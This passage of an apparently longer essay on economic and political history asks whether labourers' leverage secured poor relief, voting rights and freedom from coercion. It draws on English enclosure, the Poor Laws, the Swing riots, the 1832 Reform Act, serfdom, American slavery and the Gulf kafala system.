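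Enclosure raised wheat yields by an estimated 45 percent in parishes where chance determined whether it went ahead, and by about 10 percent on average across all parishes. It also made landownership more unequal, adding 22 points to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100 and averaged 74 in the parishes studied. In Barton-upon-Humber, in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 percent of the parish after enclosure. More people also left enclosed parishes. Enclosure probably increased the country's food production, but Parliament did not require the people who gained to compensate everyone who lost.

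### The right to parish relief

Labourers who could not support themselves could turn to the parish for relief. The system Hume knew, which historians call the Old Poor Law, dated from acts of 1598 and 1601. Local officials called overseers had to find work for the able-bodied, apprentice poor children, and give money to people too old or disabled to work. Boyer sees the acts as an attempt to prevent starvation and keep order after a run of terrible harvests.

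Most early paupers (people who received poor relief) had very little leverage. By the late seventeenth century, most people collecting weekly pensions in many parishes were sixty or older, and women outnumbered men by as much as three to one. Parishes nevertheless became more generous to them. Relief spending per head of population, adjusted for prices, rose 84 percent between 1696 and about 1750, and larger pensions, especially for the old, accounted for much of the increase.

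The legal historian Lorie Charlesworth argues in *Welfare's Forgotten Past* that settled poor people had an enforceable legal right to relief when they were destitute. If the overseers refused, an applicant could complain to a magistrate, who could summon the overseers and order them to pay. Charlesworth acknowledges that some historians reject this claim. One difficulty is that overseers and magistrates decided who counted as destitute and how much they needed, so a pauper could insist on relief but seldom on a particular sum. Still, paupers had officials who were obliged to hear them, unlike the refugees Arendt described.

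The right to relief depended on belonging to the parish. Under the Settlement Act of 1662 and later laws, each person had one parish of settlement, usually gained through birth, marriage, apprenticeship or a year's service. Until 1795, other parishes could send away newcomers who seemed likely to need relief, and after that they could still remove people who applied for it. According to Boyer, parishes mainly used these powers against migrants they did not expect to profit from, such as single women, older workers and men with large families.

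In 1803 the Court of King's Bench held that a parish had to relieve even destitute foreigners with no settlement anywhere. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, based this duty on "the law of humanity, which is anterior to all positive laws". Charlesworth treats the case as confirming a right to relief for people who did not belong. But parishes did not always provide relief in practice. A review in Times Higher Education describes the case of Harriet Williams, a widowed servant who fell ill in Exeter in 1829. The parish refused her relief because she had no settlement there, and the people removing her left her beside a hedge.

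### Did relief serve the farmers?

After 1750, relief grew from about 1 percent of national income to a peak of 2.7 percent in 1818–20, well above the level in other European countries. More of it went to men of working age. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire adopted a scale that topped up household incomes according to bread prices and family size. Many southern parishes used similar scales when food was expensive, paid allowances to labourers with several children, and supported men who had no work in winter.

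In an essay for Econlib, Boyer argues that farmers encouraged some of this relief spending because it saved them money. Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, but workers who could not support themselves through the winter might leave for another farm or a town. A farmer could keep them by paying wages all year, or by laying them off after the harvest and letting the parish support them until he needed them again. The second method was cheaper because shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers who hired nobody also paid the poor rate, the local tax that funded relief.

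Suppose a labourer's family needs 10 shillings a week, or £26 a year, to stay in the village. If farmers employ the man all year, they pay the whole £26. If they employ him for 40 weeks, they pay £20 in wages, and the parish pays £6 for the other 12 weeks. Where farmers who hire labour pay two-thirds of the poor rate, they contribute £4 of that £6, so the worker costs them £24 and other ratepayers cover the remaining £2. The family still receives £26. Farmers could arrange this because large ratepayers had up to six votes each in parish elections.

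If Boyer is right, a humane law also served employers, and labourers' leverage partly determined how generous it was. Farmers would have supported the men in winter because they wanted them for the harvest and knew they could leave. Relief also made leaving harder. Aidt and Leon's *Structural factors or contagion* reports that relief supplied about a fifth of farm labourers' income and that labourers lost their claim to it if they moved to another parish.

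Relief may also have grown because more people were poor. Farm labourers' real wages fell by about 19 percent in the southern grain counties between the late 1760s and 1795, and the spinning work that women and children did at home was disappearing. Thomas Malthus and the economist David Ricardo thought relief created the poverty it was meant to cure, by weakening the incentive to work and save and encouraging people to marry without the means to support children. The historian Steven King argued in 2000 that northern and southern parishes had different "welfare cultures", with different ideas among both officials and the poor about what the parish owed.

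In 1802–03, between 15 and 23 percent of people in the grain-growing south received relief, compared with less than 10 percent in the north. Boyer's theory predicts this gap, but greater poverty in the south or a more generous local tradition would also produce it. Better evidence comes from the royal commission that investigated the poor laws in 1832–34, which reported that farmers dismissed and rehired labourers "according to their daily or even hourly want of them". The commissioners wanted to discredit relief outside the workhouse, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Boyer claims only that farmers' savings explain some of the increase. His theory explains little about the pensions of elderly widows, because farmers were not retaining them for harvest work.

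### The Swing riots

In August 1830 labourers in east Kent began breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from straw and husks. By the following spring there had been nearly 3,000 incidents across much of England. Rioters burned barns and ricks, demanded money and higher wages, and attacked poor-law officials. The riots took their name from "Captain Swing", an imaginary leader whose name was signed on threatening letters to farmers.

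Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in those without. Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer.

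Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate that effect. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in 1830, but they had not been more violent before. By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, while a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

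The larger figure is hard to take literally because newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked them, so each machine on record probably represents several others. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the estimate of how many riots they caused. Machines also provoked about three times as much rioting in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where labourers could leave for factory work and so had less reason to risk being hanged.

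The role of enclosure is less clear. Caprettini and Voth found that machines led to more riots where landowners had enclosed more land, though they call this only suggestive. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, compared 9,484 parishes and found no link between enclosure and riots. Both findings could be true if losing the commons did not itself cause riots but made the loss of winter work harder to bear.

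Aidt and Leon-Ablan found more riots in grain-growing areas and in parishes with more craftsmen, traders and professionals, who could help organise them. Parishes that had sent more petitions to Parliament also rioted more. Riots then spread as people imitated those in other places, adding about three more on average for every riot that local conditions produced directly.

*The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021), a week-by-week study, found that one riot nearby raised the number of riots in a parish by more than 50 percent. News travelled through personal contacts and trading fairs, and the study found no sign that coaches or newspapers helped spread it. Arrests reduced later rioting in the same parish but not in neighbouring ones. Labourers thus could cause real damage, but they relied on local organisers and the example of nearby riots to do so.

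The authorities were slow to respond, and some farmers and parishes agreed to raise wages or relief. The Whig government that took office in November 1830 was much harsher. The University of Warwick's *Captain Swing* suggests that the government could count on wider public support because it was also promising political reform. It sent special commissions of judges to five counties. One of the judges, Edward Alderson, told convicted men in Berkshire, "You will see your friends and relations no more", according to the Tasmanian Family History Society's *Swing Rioters Beneath the Southern Cross*.

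*Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing* (Griffin, 2009) gives the results of the special commissions, and *Rural Unrest in the 1830s* (The Peel Web) gives totals for all courts.

| Outcome | Special commissions | All courts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tried | 992 | 1,976 |
| Death sentences | 227 | 252 |
| Hanged | 5 | 19 |
| Sentences of transportation to Australia | 359 | 505 |
| Sentences of imprisonment | 254 | 644 |

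The rioters had killed nobody. The courts acquitted about 800 of the accused or released them on a promise of good behaviour, so the trials were not a mere formality. Griffin shows that the sentences did not end the protests. Labourers in the south-east set more fires in 1831 than in any year before the riots, and the protests did not fade until the autumn of 1833.

The riots may have won labourers some time. Caprettini and Voth reported in an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* that, for decades afterwards, farmers in the affected areas were slower to adopt new technology and inventors there were slower to patent it. The riots also helped push Parliament towards the 1832 Reform Act, though it did not give farm labourers the vote.

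### The New Poor Law

The cost of relief and fear of the labourers led the government to appoint the royal commission in 1832. Its report, by the economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick, proposed a rule called "less eligibility". Under this rule, a pauper would always be worse off than the lowest-paid independent labourer, so that nobody who could find work would prefer relief. Able-bodied people and their families would get help only inside a workhouse. The historian M. A. Crowther writes that fear of the workhouse was meant to be a "stimulant to exertion".

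Malthus had wanted to abolish the poor law gradually, but Senior and Chadwick rejected abolition. They wrote that some people would always be in danger of dying for lack of food, and that denying them relief was "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind". By their reasoning, the poor kept a claim to survival even when nobody wanted their work. But they also appealed to landowners' interests by saying in their report that heavy relief had halved rents in many parishes.

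The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions under a central commission in London, which reduced farmers' control of relief. Workhouses separated husbands from wives and parents from children, and put inmates in uniform. Real relief spending per head fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. The Act changed less than its designers wanted. Many unions went on helping people at home, often because this was cheaper. Lynn Hollen Lees found that in nine urban districts around 1850, most of the working-age men who got help still received it outside the workhouse.

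Magistrates lost most of their power to order relief. Two together could still order a union to support an old or infirm person at home, and one could order emergency help if an overseer refused it. Paupers also had some defenders outside the system. In 1845 the public learned that hungry inmates of the Andover workhouse had been gnawing scraps of meat off the bones they crushed for fertiliser. Newspapers took up the story, a parliamentary committee investigated, and in 1847 Parliament replaced the central commission with a board that answered to it more directly.

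The 1832 Reform Act also barred anyone who had received parish relief in the previous year from voting in a borough, and an 1867 act extended the rule to the counties. At first this affected few farm labourers, since hardly any of them could vote. After most male householders in the countryside gained the vote in 1884, a labourer could lose it by accepting relief in a bad winter. From 1885, people who had received only medical help kept their votes. Parliament removed the disqualification for everyone else in 1918.

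### What paupers kept and lost

Paupers in England could still claim enough relief from their parish to stay alive, and they kept a limited right of appeal. To receive relief, many had to live apart from their families and give up their freedom of movement, and those who would otherwise have qualified to vote lost that right. Under the Anatomy Act of 1832, workhouse officials could send paupers' unclaimed bodies to medical schools for dissection.

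Leverage explains much of the change in how generously parishes treated able-bodied labourers. Relief grew while it helped farmers keep workers, and shrank after farmers lost much of their control over it. The threat of revolt helped labourers less than it would in Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model. In 1830 they badly frightened the government, which responded with trials and workhouses, probably because it could suppress scattered villages without too much difficulty. This fits Acemoglu's later point that an elite will use repression if doing so is easy enough.

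Leverage is a much weaker explanation for why parishes supported the old and disabled for so long. Mutual insurance may account for part of it, since a shopkeeper who paid the poor rate could imagine needing relief in old age, like the players in Vanderschraaf's game. Great landowners had little reason to fear this, but they had to pay too. Law, local custom and a widespread belief that people should not starve also seem to have mattered. But in the 1870s Poor Law unions across the country cut relief outside the workhouse for every kind of pauper, including the old, and the number receiving it fell by a third in five years.

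Arendt's view that protection depends on membership also fits much of the evidence. The parish was a small political community, and a person without a settlement could find, as Harriet Williams did, that no one nearby accepted responsibility for her. Settlement law survived until 1948. But membership secured only minimal protection, and Parliament could make the terms of that protection much harsher without removing anyone's settlement.

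A comparison with Ireland suggests that even this minimal right to relief was worth having. The poor law that Parliament gave Ireland in 1838 included no legal right to relief. About a million people died in the famine that followed the failure of the potato crop in 1845. Ireland was much poorer than England and depended far more on one crop, so the missing right cannot explain the whole difference. But officials in Ireland could lawfully turn starving people away when the workhouses were full, and in 1847 Parliament barred anyone holding more than a quarter of an acre from public relief.

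## Whether riots and mass armies won the vote

The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 got trials, transportation and a harsher poor law, but their riots may have helped other people get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the share of English people who could vote from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent. Economists have used the riots to test whether fear of revolution helped the Act pass. Others have looked for similar effects from revolutions abroad and from mass conscription.

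### Riots and the 1831 election

Before 1832, England's 244 constituencies sent 489 members to the House of Commons. Many constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland, while Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own. Earl Grey's Whig government called an election in the spring of 1831 to get a larger majority for its reform bill. Nearly all Whigs supported the bill and nearly all Tories opposed it, so the election was effectively a referendum on it.

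Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each constituency, about nine on average. They compared this count with the share of seats won in 1831 by reformers (Whigs and their Radical allies), controlling for each constituency's earlier politics, electorate and economy. Each extra riot was associated with a reformers' share 0.47 percentage points higher. The share was about 5 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots than in the quarter with the fewest. Across England, the reformers' share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, so an effect of 5 points would explain a little over a third of the increase.

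Riots might have been more common in places that were already changing their politics for other reasons. Aidt and Franck therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects the number of riots but should not affect votes in any other way. By their account, the riots spread outwards from Sevenoaks in Kent, and places farther away had fewer, so they used the number of days it took to walk from Sevenoaks to each constituency to predict the number of riots there. By this method, each riot added 2.53 points to the reformers' share, about five times as much as in the simpler comparison.

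Aidt and Franck also checked the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, and found no link between its results and where the riots later broke out. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference in 1831 either. They concluded that voters who had seen riots close by became afraid of revolution, and that the reformers would not have won their majority otherwise.

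### A smaller effect than it first seemed

The larger estimate is hard to believe if it applies everywhere. The average constituency had about nine riots nearby, so the estimate implies that the riots added more than 20 points to the reformers' share, and that the reformers would have lost seats without them.

Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the two estimates differ because the effect of riots varied from place to place and each additional riot had a different effect from the last. Both methods produce an average, but they weight constituencies differently. The instrument gives most weight to places where distance from Sevenoaks strongly affected the number of riots. The two averages can therefore differ even if neither method is biased. Saiegh's online appendix repeats the instrumented estimate for each farming region.

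| Farming region | Constituencies | Estimated change in reformers' share per riot |
|---|---|---|
| Cereals (mainly the south-east) | 117 | −0.2 points |
| Dairy (mainly the south-west) | 72 | +6.1 points |
| Other (mainly the north) | 55 | +0.2 points |

Only the dairy figure is clearly different from zero. The cereal region had an average of 16 riots near each constituency, compared with fewer than 4 elsewhere. If fear of rioters decided the election, it is odd that the effect does not show up in the cereal region. Riots had most of their effect in the 127 contests for open seats and made little difference where a sitting member stood again.

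The instrument is also less precise than it looks, because constituencies in the same county are all about the same distance from Sevenoaks and so do not provide 244 independent observations. After accounting for this, Saiegh could no longer rule out that the riots had no effect, at least in the version without other controls.

Saiegh then estimated that the riots might have changed 23 seats if he counted riots within 10 kilometres, or 46 if he counted those within 50. Moving 46 seats to the other side would have reduced the government's majority by 92 votes, but its average majority in 42 votes on reform was 96.5. He concluded that the bill would have passed anyway.

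This calculation assumes nothing else would have changed. A government with a thin majority might have found it harder to overcome opposition from the House of Lords, which rejected the bill that autumn. Even so, Aidt and Franck's claim that the riots created the reformers' majority is probably too strong. The evidence fits better with the riots adding a few dozen seats in an election the reformers were likely to win anyway.

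### Fear of revolution or demand for police

Even if riots did move voters towards the Whigs, those voters may have wanted better policing rather than feared revolution. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) makes this argument. In 1830 most of England had no professional police. Landowners served in volunteer cavalry and paid private associations to prosecute criminals. The gentry had long opposed a paid police force because they feared that the king would control it. Giving taxpayers the vote and their representatives control of spending made such a force acceptable. On this account, property owners got the vote, much as shareholders do, because they were putting up the money.

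Some of the evidence comes from the vote that brought down the Duke of Wellington's Tory government in November 1830, while the riots were at their height. Members for English counties were more likely to vote against Wellington if their counties had more rioters. The leader of the Tory rebels, Sir Edward Knatchbull of Kent, opposed parliamentary reform, so he is unlikely to have been trying to prevent a revolution by extending the vote. Later in the decade, towns near places where rioters had been arrested spent about 35 percent more per head on their new police forces than other towns did, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak.

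Investors seem to have thought either reform or force could work. Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015) found that yields on British government bonds, which rise when lenders are nervous, fell after reforms and also after repression.

On either explanation, labourers affected politics by causing damage, but other people benefited. The Act gave the vote to men who occupied borough property worth £10 a year and to better-off tenants in the counties. Farm labourers did not qualify, and Aidt and Franck say everyone knew this beforehand. In their view, voters hoped to satisfy middle-class radicals who might otherwise have led the labourers in a revolution. If so, the labourers' riots won the vote for their potential leaders and may have left the labourers with fewer allies.

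Some poorer men even lost the vote. Cox and colleagues point out that the Act removed many voters who lived outside their boroughs, and that the number of voters fell in a third of the boroughs that survived. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote goes to the people who threaten revolution, but farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

### The one-vote majority

Before the election, the Commons approved the reform bill's second reading by only 302 votes to 301, after the debate of 22 March 1831. Among the English members, 37 Tories supported the bill and eight Whigs opposed it, so the result depended on members who broke with their party. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, used this vote to compare fear of revolution with public opinion and self-interest.

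Rural riots in a member's county had no measurable effect on his vote. Urban violence seemed to affect votes when Aidt and Franck looked at it alone, but when they compared all the kinds of unrest together, only petitions for reform and peaceful reform meetings still had a clear effect. The bill would add county seats, and members who held such seats were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members. Yet members whose constituencies the bill would abolish were no more likely than others to oppose it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were simply protecting their jobs.

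Aidt and Franck read the petitions and meetings as evidence that public opinion persuaded members of Parliament. This is plausible, but a peaceful crowd can also be frightening. The data can't show whether members took a meeting like the one in Warwickshire in May 1830, which drew more than 100,000 people, as an argument for reform or as a warning.

The strongest case for leverage may come from a later stage that neither study tests. In May 1832 Grey resigned because the king would not commit to creating enough new lords to pass the bill. Protests broke out in the Midlands and the north, and reformers put up placards urging people to withdraw their gold from the banks. The king gave way within days. Many of those with gold to withdraw were in the middle class that the bill would enfranchise, and they were threatening to withhold something the government needed.

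### When sharing the vote benefits an elite

An elite may also extend the vote without being threatened, because it expects better government. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico made this argument in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). Politicians can win a small electorate by giving favours to a majority of its voters. As the electorate grows, each favour has to be smaller, so politicians do better by offering services that benefit everyone.

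A made-up town shows how this works:

1. The town has ten voters and £100 to spend. A sewer would use up all the money and be worth £12 to each voter.
2. A candidate can defeat the sewer by promising the money to six voters, who get almost £17 each.
3. Nobody knows in advance who the six will be. Each voter can expect £10 on average, which is less than the sewer is worth.
4. If the town doubles its electorate to twenty, a candidate needs eleven votes. The £100 now provides only about £9 for each of them, so they prefer the sewer.

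The original ten voters gain by sharing the vote, even though nobody has threatened them. They gain nothing more by extending it beyond twenty, which can also explain why the reform of 1832 stopped where it did. Lizzeri and Persico were thinking of real sewers, because Britain's growing industrial towns badly needed clean water and drainage. But much of the spending on these came decades after 1832, and the fierce opposition to the bill shows that a large part of the elite expected to lose from it.

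On this theory, people without leverage can get the vote, but only if their voting is useful to those who already have it. If the ten original voters could buy clean water privately, they would have no reason to let anyone else vote.

### Revolutions in other countries

In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied whether fear of revolution led to wider voting rights in European countries from 1820 to 1938, since one reform in one country can't show how often this happens. A government's fear is hard to measure, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. Those revolutions could both warn rulers and encourage rebels.

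They found that one more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major suffrage reform. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year was 4 percent, for example, it would rise to just under 7 percent. Democratic Audit's summary of the research, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, adds that the link was stronger between countries that were close together or had similar languages.

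This is better evidence for a general pattern than the British case, but revolutions spread ideas as well as fear. Someone in Brussels who read about the Paris revolution of 1830 might have concluded that the king was in danger, or that the French had been right. Both reactions would probably be stronger in a nearby country with the same language. Aidt and Jensen controlled for many other influences, including income, education and war, but could not observe what rulers were thinking.

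Treisman examined historical accounts of about 270 democratisations to find out whether rulers had chosen to share power. Theories in which they did so deliberately, whether from fear or for some other advantage, fitted between 22 and 39 percent of cases. Rulers' mistakes contributed to between 67 and 85 percent. Louis-Philippe of France, for instance, underestimated the opposition until it overthrew him in 1848. These findings are evidence against the idea that elites usually calculate their concessions. They are weaker evidence against the importance of leverage, because Louis-Philippe's mistake led to his overthrow only because his opponents were able to force him out.

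### Soldiers, taxes and votes

The best-known statistical work on mass armies is mostly about taxes rather than voting. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from about 8 percent in 1914 to 60 percent by 1920, while rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the First World War.

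Scheve and Stasavage explain this partly by an argument about fairness. People said that if the state conscripted poor men, it should conscript rich men's money too. This differs from simple leverage, because the state could punish men who refused to serve, but the argument would have had little force if the state had not needed so many of them. In an earlier study, Scheve and Stasavage found that wider voting rights had much less effect on inheritance taxes than mass war did. That is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory depends on the poor using their votes to tax the rich.

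The link between armies and the vote is less certain. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. But Southern states in the US still refused to register Black soldiers who came home from the same war.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to show that armies grew so large because railways could move and supply far more men. They found little sign that the French Revolution had increased the size of armies. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision weapons made huge armies less useful. Ordinary men's military leverage therefore rose and fell largely because of changes in technology.

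If rights depended on military leverage, they should have weakened as armies shrank. The clearest change has been in taxes. The top US income tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1973, when the draft ended, to 28 percent in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the case for taxing the rich became less persuasive once governments stopped conscripting everyone else, though global competition and changing economic ideas probably mattered too.

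Voting rights have held up much better. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Conscription ended two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote. Britain, France and Germany also stopped conscripting men without taking away anyone's vote. The end of conscription does not seem to explain why democracy has weakened in some countries. Hungary's government weakened the courts and the press after 2010, several years after conscription ended, but Turkey's government did much the same while keeping conscription.

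This is evidence that a right can outlast the military need that helped win it. But it covers only about fifty years, and these countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. Losing all these kinds of leverage at once would be a much harder test.

### How women won the vote

Women's suffrage fits the theory of revolution poorly. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele compares Britain, France and the United States and argues that suffrage depended mostly on whether politicians competed closely enough to want new voters and whether women were organised enough to press their claim and show which party might benefit.

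In Britain, many Liberals supported women's suffrage in principle but feared that a law covering only women with property would help the Conservatives. In 1912 the largest suffrage organisation began raising money and campaigning for Labour candidates, which put Liberal seats at risk. In France, the Radical party worried that women would vote as Catholic priests told them to. The Chamber of Deputies passed a women's suffrage bill in 1919, but the Senate blocked it and later ones. French women did not get the vote until 1944, when a provisional government without a Senate granted it.

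British suffragists did hurt the Liberals, but only through elections in which men alone could vote. Their method would have failed if the government had ignored the results. Party competition can therefore extend rights to people with little power, as long as elections already work and some party expects to gain. Women also did a great deal of paid and unpaid work on which everyone relied, but French women did this work too and got the vote 26 years later than British women.

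### Keeping the vote

There is fairly good evidence that pressure helps people win the vote, though fear of revolution is only one kind of pressure and may not be the most important. There is much less evidence about keeping the vote, because most of these studies measure what happened around the time of a reform. To learn whether the vote lasts without leverage, researchers would need to follow people who won it and then lost much of their leverage. The middle-class men who gained the vote in 1832 kept their leverage, because they grew richer over the following decades and the government relied on their taxes.

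People can also lose the vote for reasons unrelated to how they won it. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman found that conflict between elites and the masses drove less than a third of reversals from democracy to authoritarian rule. Soldiers may seize power to protect their budgets, for example, or politicians may do so to keep out rivals. In such a coup, people whom nobody needs could lose the vote even if nobody had set out to take it from them. They would also find it harder to win back the vote than British reformers found it to win reform in 1832, because they would have nothing to withhold.

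## Whether being useful protects people

Being needed does not always keep workers safe, even when they seem able to withhold their work and no machine or cheaper worker has replaced them. An employer who needs workers can either pay them enough to stay or stop them from leaving. Landowners and governments have done both, sometimes in response to the same shortage.

### How scarce labour led to serfdom

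In 1550 most Russian peasants could still leave one landowner for another. A century later they were serfs, tied by law to an estate or its owner. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that this happened because their labour was scarce. In his account, the Moscow state was almost constantly at war and paid many of its soldiers in land. The land was worth little without peasants to farm it, and peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Great lords could attract those who remained by offering privileges and protection. The soldiers could not match these offers, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and over several decades it did.

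Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. If land is free, a free peasant will not work for a landlord for less than he could make on his own farm, which leaves the landlord with nothing. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, but no large class of idle landowners. Russia had plenty of land and a landowning class, so its peasants lost their freedom.

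In a simple example, land is plentiful and employers compete for workers, so a free worker gets the full value of what he produces. A peasant needs £8 a year to live, and stopping him from leaving costs an employer £6 a year. The value of his work then rises from £12 to £20, perhaps because his crop can now be sold abroad.

| | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work | £12 | £20 |
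| Wage of a worker who can leave | £12 | £20 |
| Living costs of a worker who cannot leave | £8 | £8 |
| Employer's gain from a bound worker, after paying to hold him | −£2 | £6 |

The free worker is £8 better off while the bound worker gains nothing, and an employer who would once have lost money by holding him now has a good reason to do it. If the value of the work fell to £8 instead, the employer would gain nothing by holding him. Domar expected this in very crowded countries, where free workers earn barely enough to live on, so owning people is pointless and workers become free only if they stay poor.

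### Why the Black Death had opposite effects

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed at least a third of its people. English landlords tried to hold down wages and keep workers in place by law, but serfdom faded over the next century or so. East of the river Elbe, where population also fell, lords took away much of the peasants' freedom. Domar admitted that his theory did little to explain England. He suggested that English landlords were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

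*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers an explanation that covers both regions. In its model, an employer can spend money on force, such as armed guards, confiscated documents and friendly courts. Force makes refusing worse for the worker. If she could get *u* elsewhere and the employer uses force *g*, refusing leaves her with *u* − *g*, so he has to offer her only that much.

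The employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, force that cuts the wage by £1 saves him 50p on average. If the worker tries harder and succeeds nine times in ten, the same force saves him 90p. An employer who wants more effort therefore uses more force. When the product sells for a higher price, he wants more effort, so he uses more force and the worker ends up worse off. For the same reason, a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer.

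A better alternative elsewhere has the opposite effect. It makes hard work more expensive for the employer, who therefore settles for less effort and uses less force. The worker gains from both the better alternative and the reduction in force.

When workers are scarce, both the price of what they produce and what they could earn elsewhere can rise, and whether employers bind them or pay them wages depends on which rises more. Western European peasants could move to towns or take over farms emptied by the plague. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, while western buyers paid well for its grain. In the earlier example, if a nearby town sheltered runaways and the cost of holding a peasant rose from £6 to £14, the employer would lose £2 by binding him and would go back to paying wages.

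This is a plausible account, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky built it to fit a history they already knew. The historian Robert Brenner had argued that the outcome depended on how well peasants and lords were organised, and lords with enough political power could close the towns to runaways. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* provides better evidence for the effect of scarcity by comparing 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. All these villages were already under serfdom, so the comparison can show what made serfdom harsher but not what started it.

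### Plantation slavery

Domar thought the American South fitted his theory almost too easily, because it had plenty of fertile land and too few people to farm it. In 1793 Eli Whitney invented a cotton gin, a machine that separates the fibre from the seeds, and enslaved people's work became much more valuable. Slavery then expanded, whereas enslaved people's position should have improved if being useful protected them. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and owners and traders moved about a million people from the older states to new cotton land, breaking up many families. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that selling people this way harms them, because it tends to move them to the most productive owners, who use the most force.

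As Arendt observed, killing a slave cost the owner money, but the amount depended on the price of a replacement. Caribbean sugar planters, who could buy more captives from Africa, worked people so hard that for most of the slave era deaths outnumbered births.

The law gave enslaved people very little protection beyond their owner's self-interest. In 1829 John Mann of North Carolina shot and wounded Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired for the year, as she ran from a whipping. A jury convicted him of assault, but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute." Mann valued Lydia's labour enough to pay for it, but the judge treated that labour as a reason to deny her protection, because he thought slaves would not work unless they submitted completely.

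### Migrant workers in the Gulf

The six Arab monarchies of the Gulf depend heavily on foreign workers. Foreign nationals number 30 million and make up more than half of the countries' combined population, according to Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot*. Most of these workers have come under a sponsorship system called *kafala*, which ties a migrant's right to live in the country to a local sponsor, usually the employer. Sponsors often hold workers' passports, and workers who wanted to change jobs traditionally needed their current employer's written permission.

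In January 2011 the United Arab Emirates let workers change employers without permission once their contracts had ended. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, used government and payroll records to measure the effect. Contracts ran for three years, so it was largely chance whether a worker's contract ended just before the reform or just after it. Real earnings rose by more than 10 percent for workers whose contracts ended after it. Their pay went from about 56 percent of the value of their work to as much as 73 percent.

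Employers needed these workers just as much before the reform. The workers earned more afterwards because they could go elsewhere, even though few did. The share changing employers when a contract ended more than doubled, but stayed below one percent a month. However, the reform also led firms to hire fewer new migrants and pay them less.

Many people have good reasons to take guest worker jobs. *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2023) describes an experiment in which construction companies offered jobs in the Emirates to randomly chosen applicants in India, who went on to earn 30 percent more. But a worker whose best alternative is a job at home that pays much less is in a weak position to refuse bad treatment.

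Other Gulf states have loosened the system, including Qatar in 2020 and Saudi Arabia in 2021. The Saudi reform let some workers change jobs without their employer's consent under narrow conditions, but Human Rights Watch pointed out at the time that it excluded domestic workers and farmers. In October 2025, Gujarat Samachar's *Saudi Arabia ends decades-old Kafala system, granting migrant workers more freedom* (2025) reported that the kingdom had abolished *kafala* for about 13 million people.

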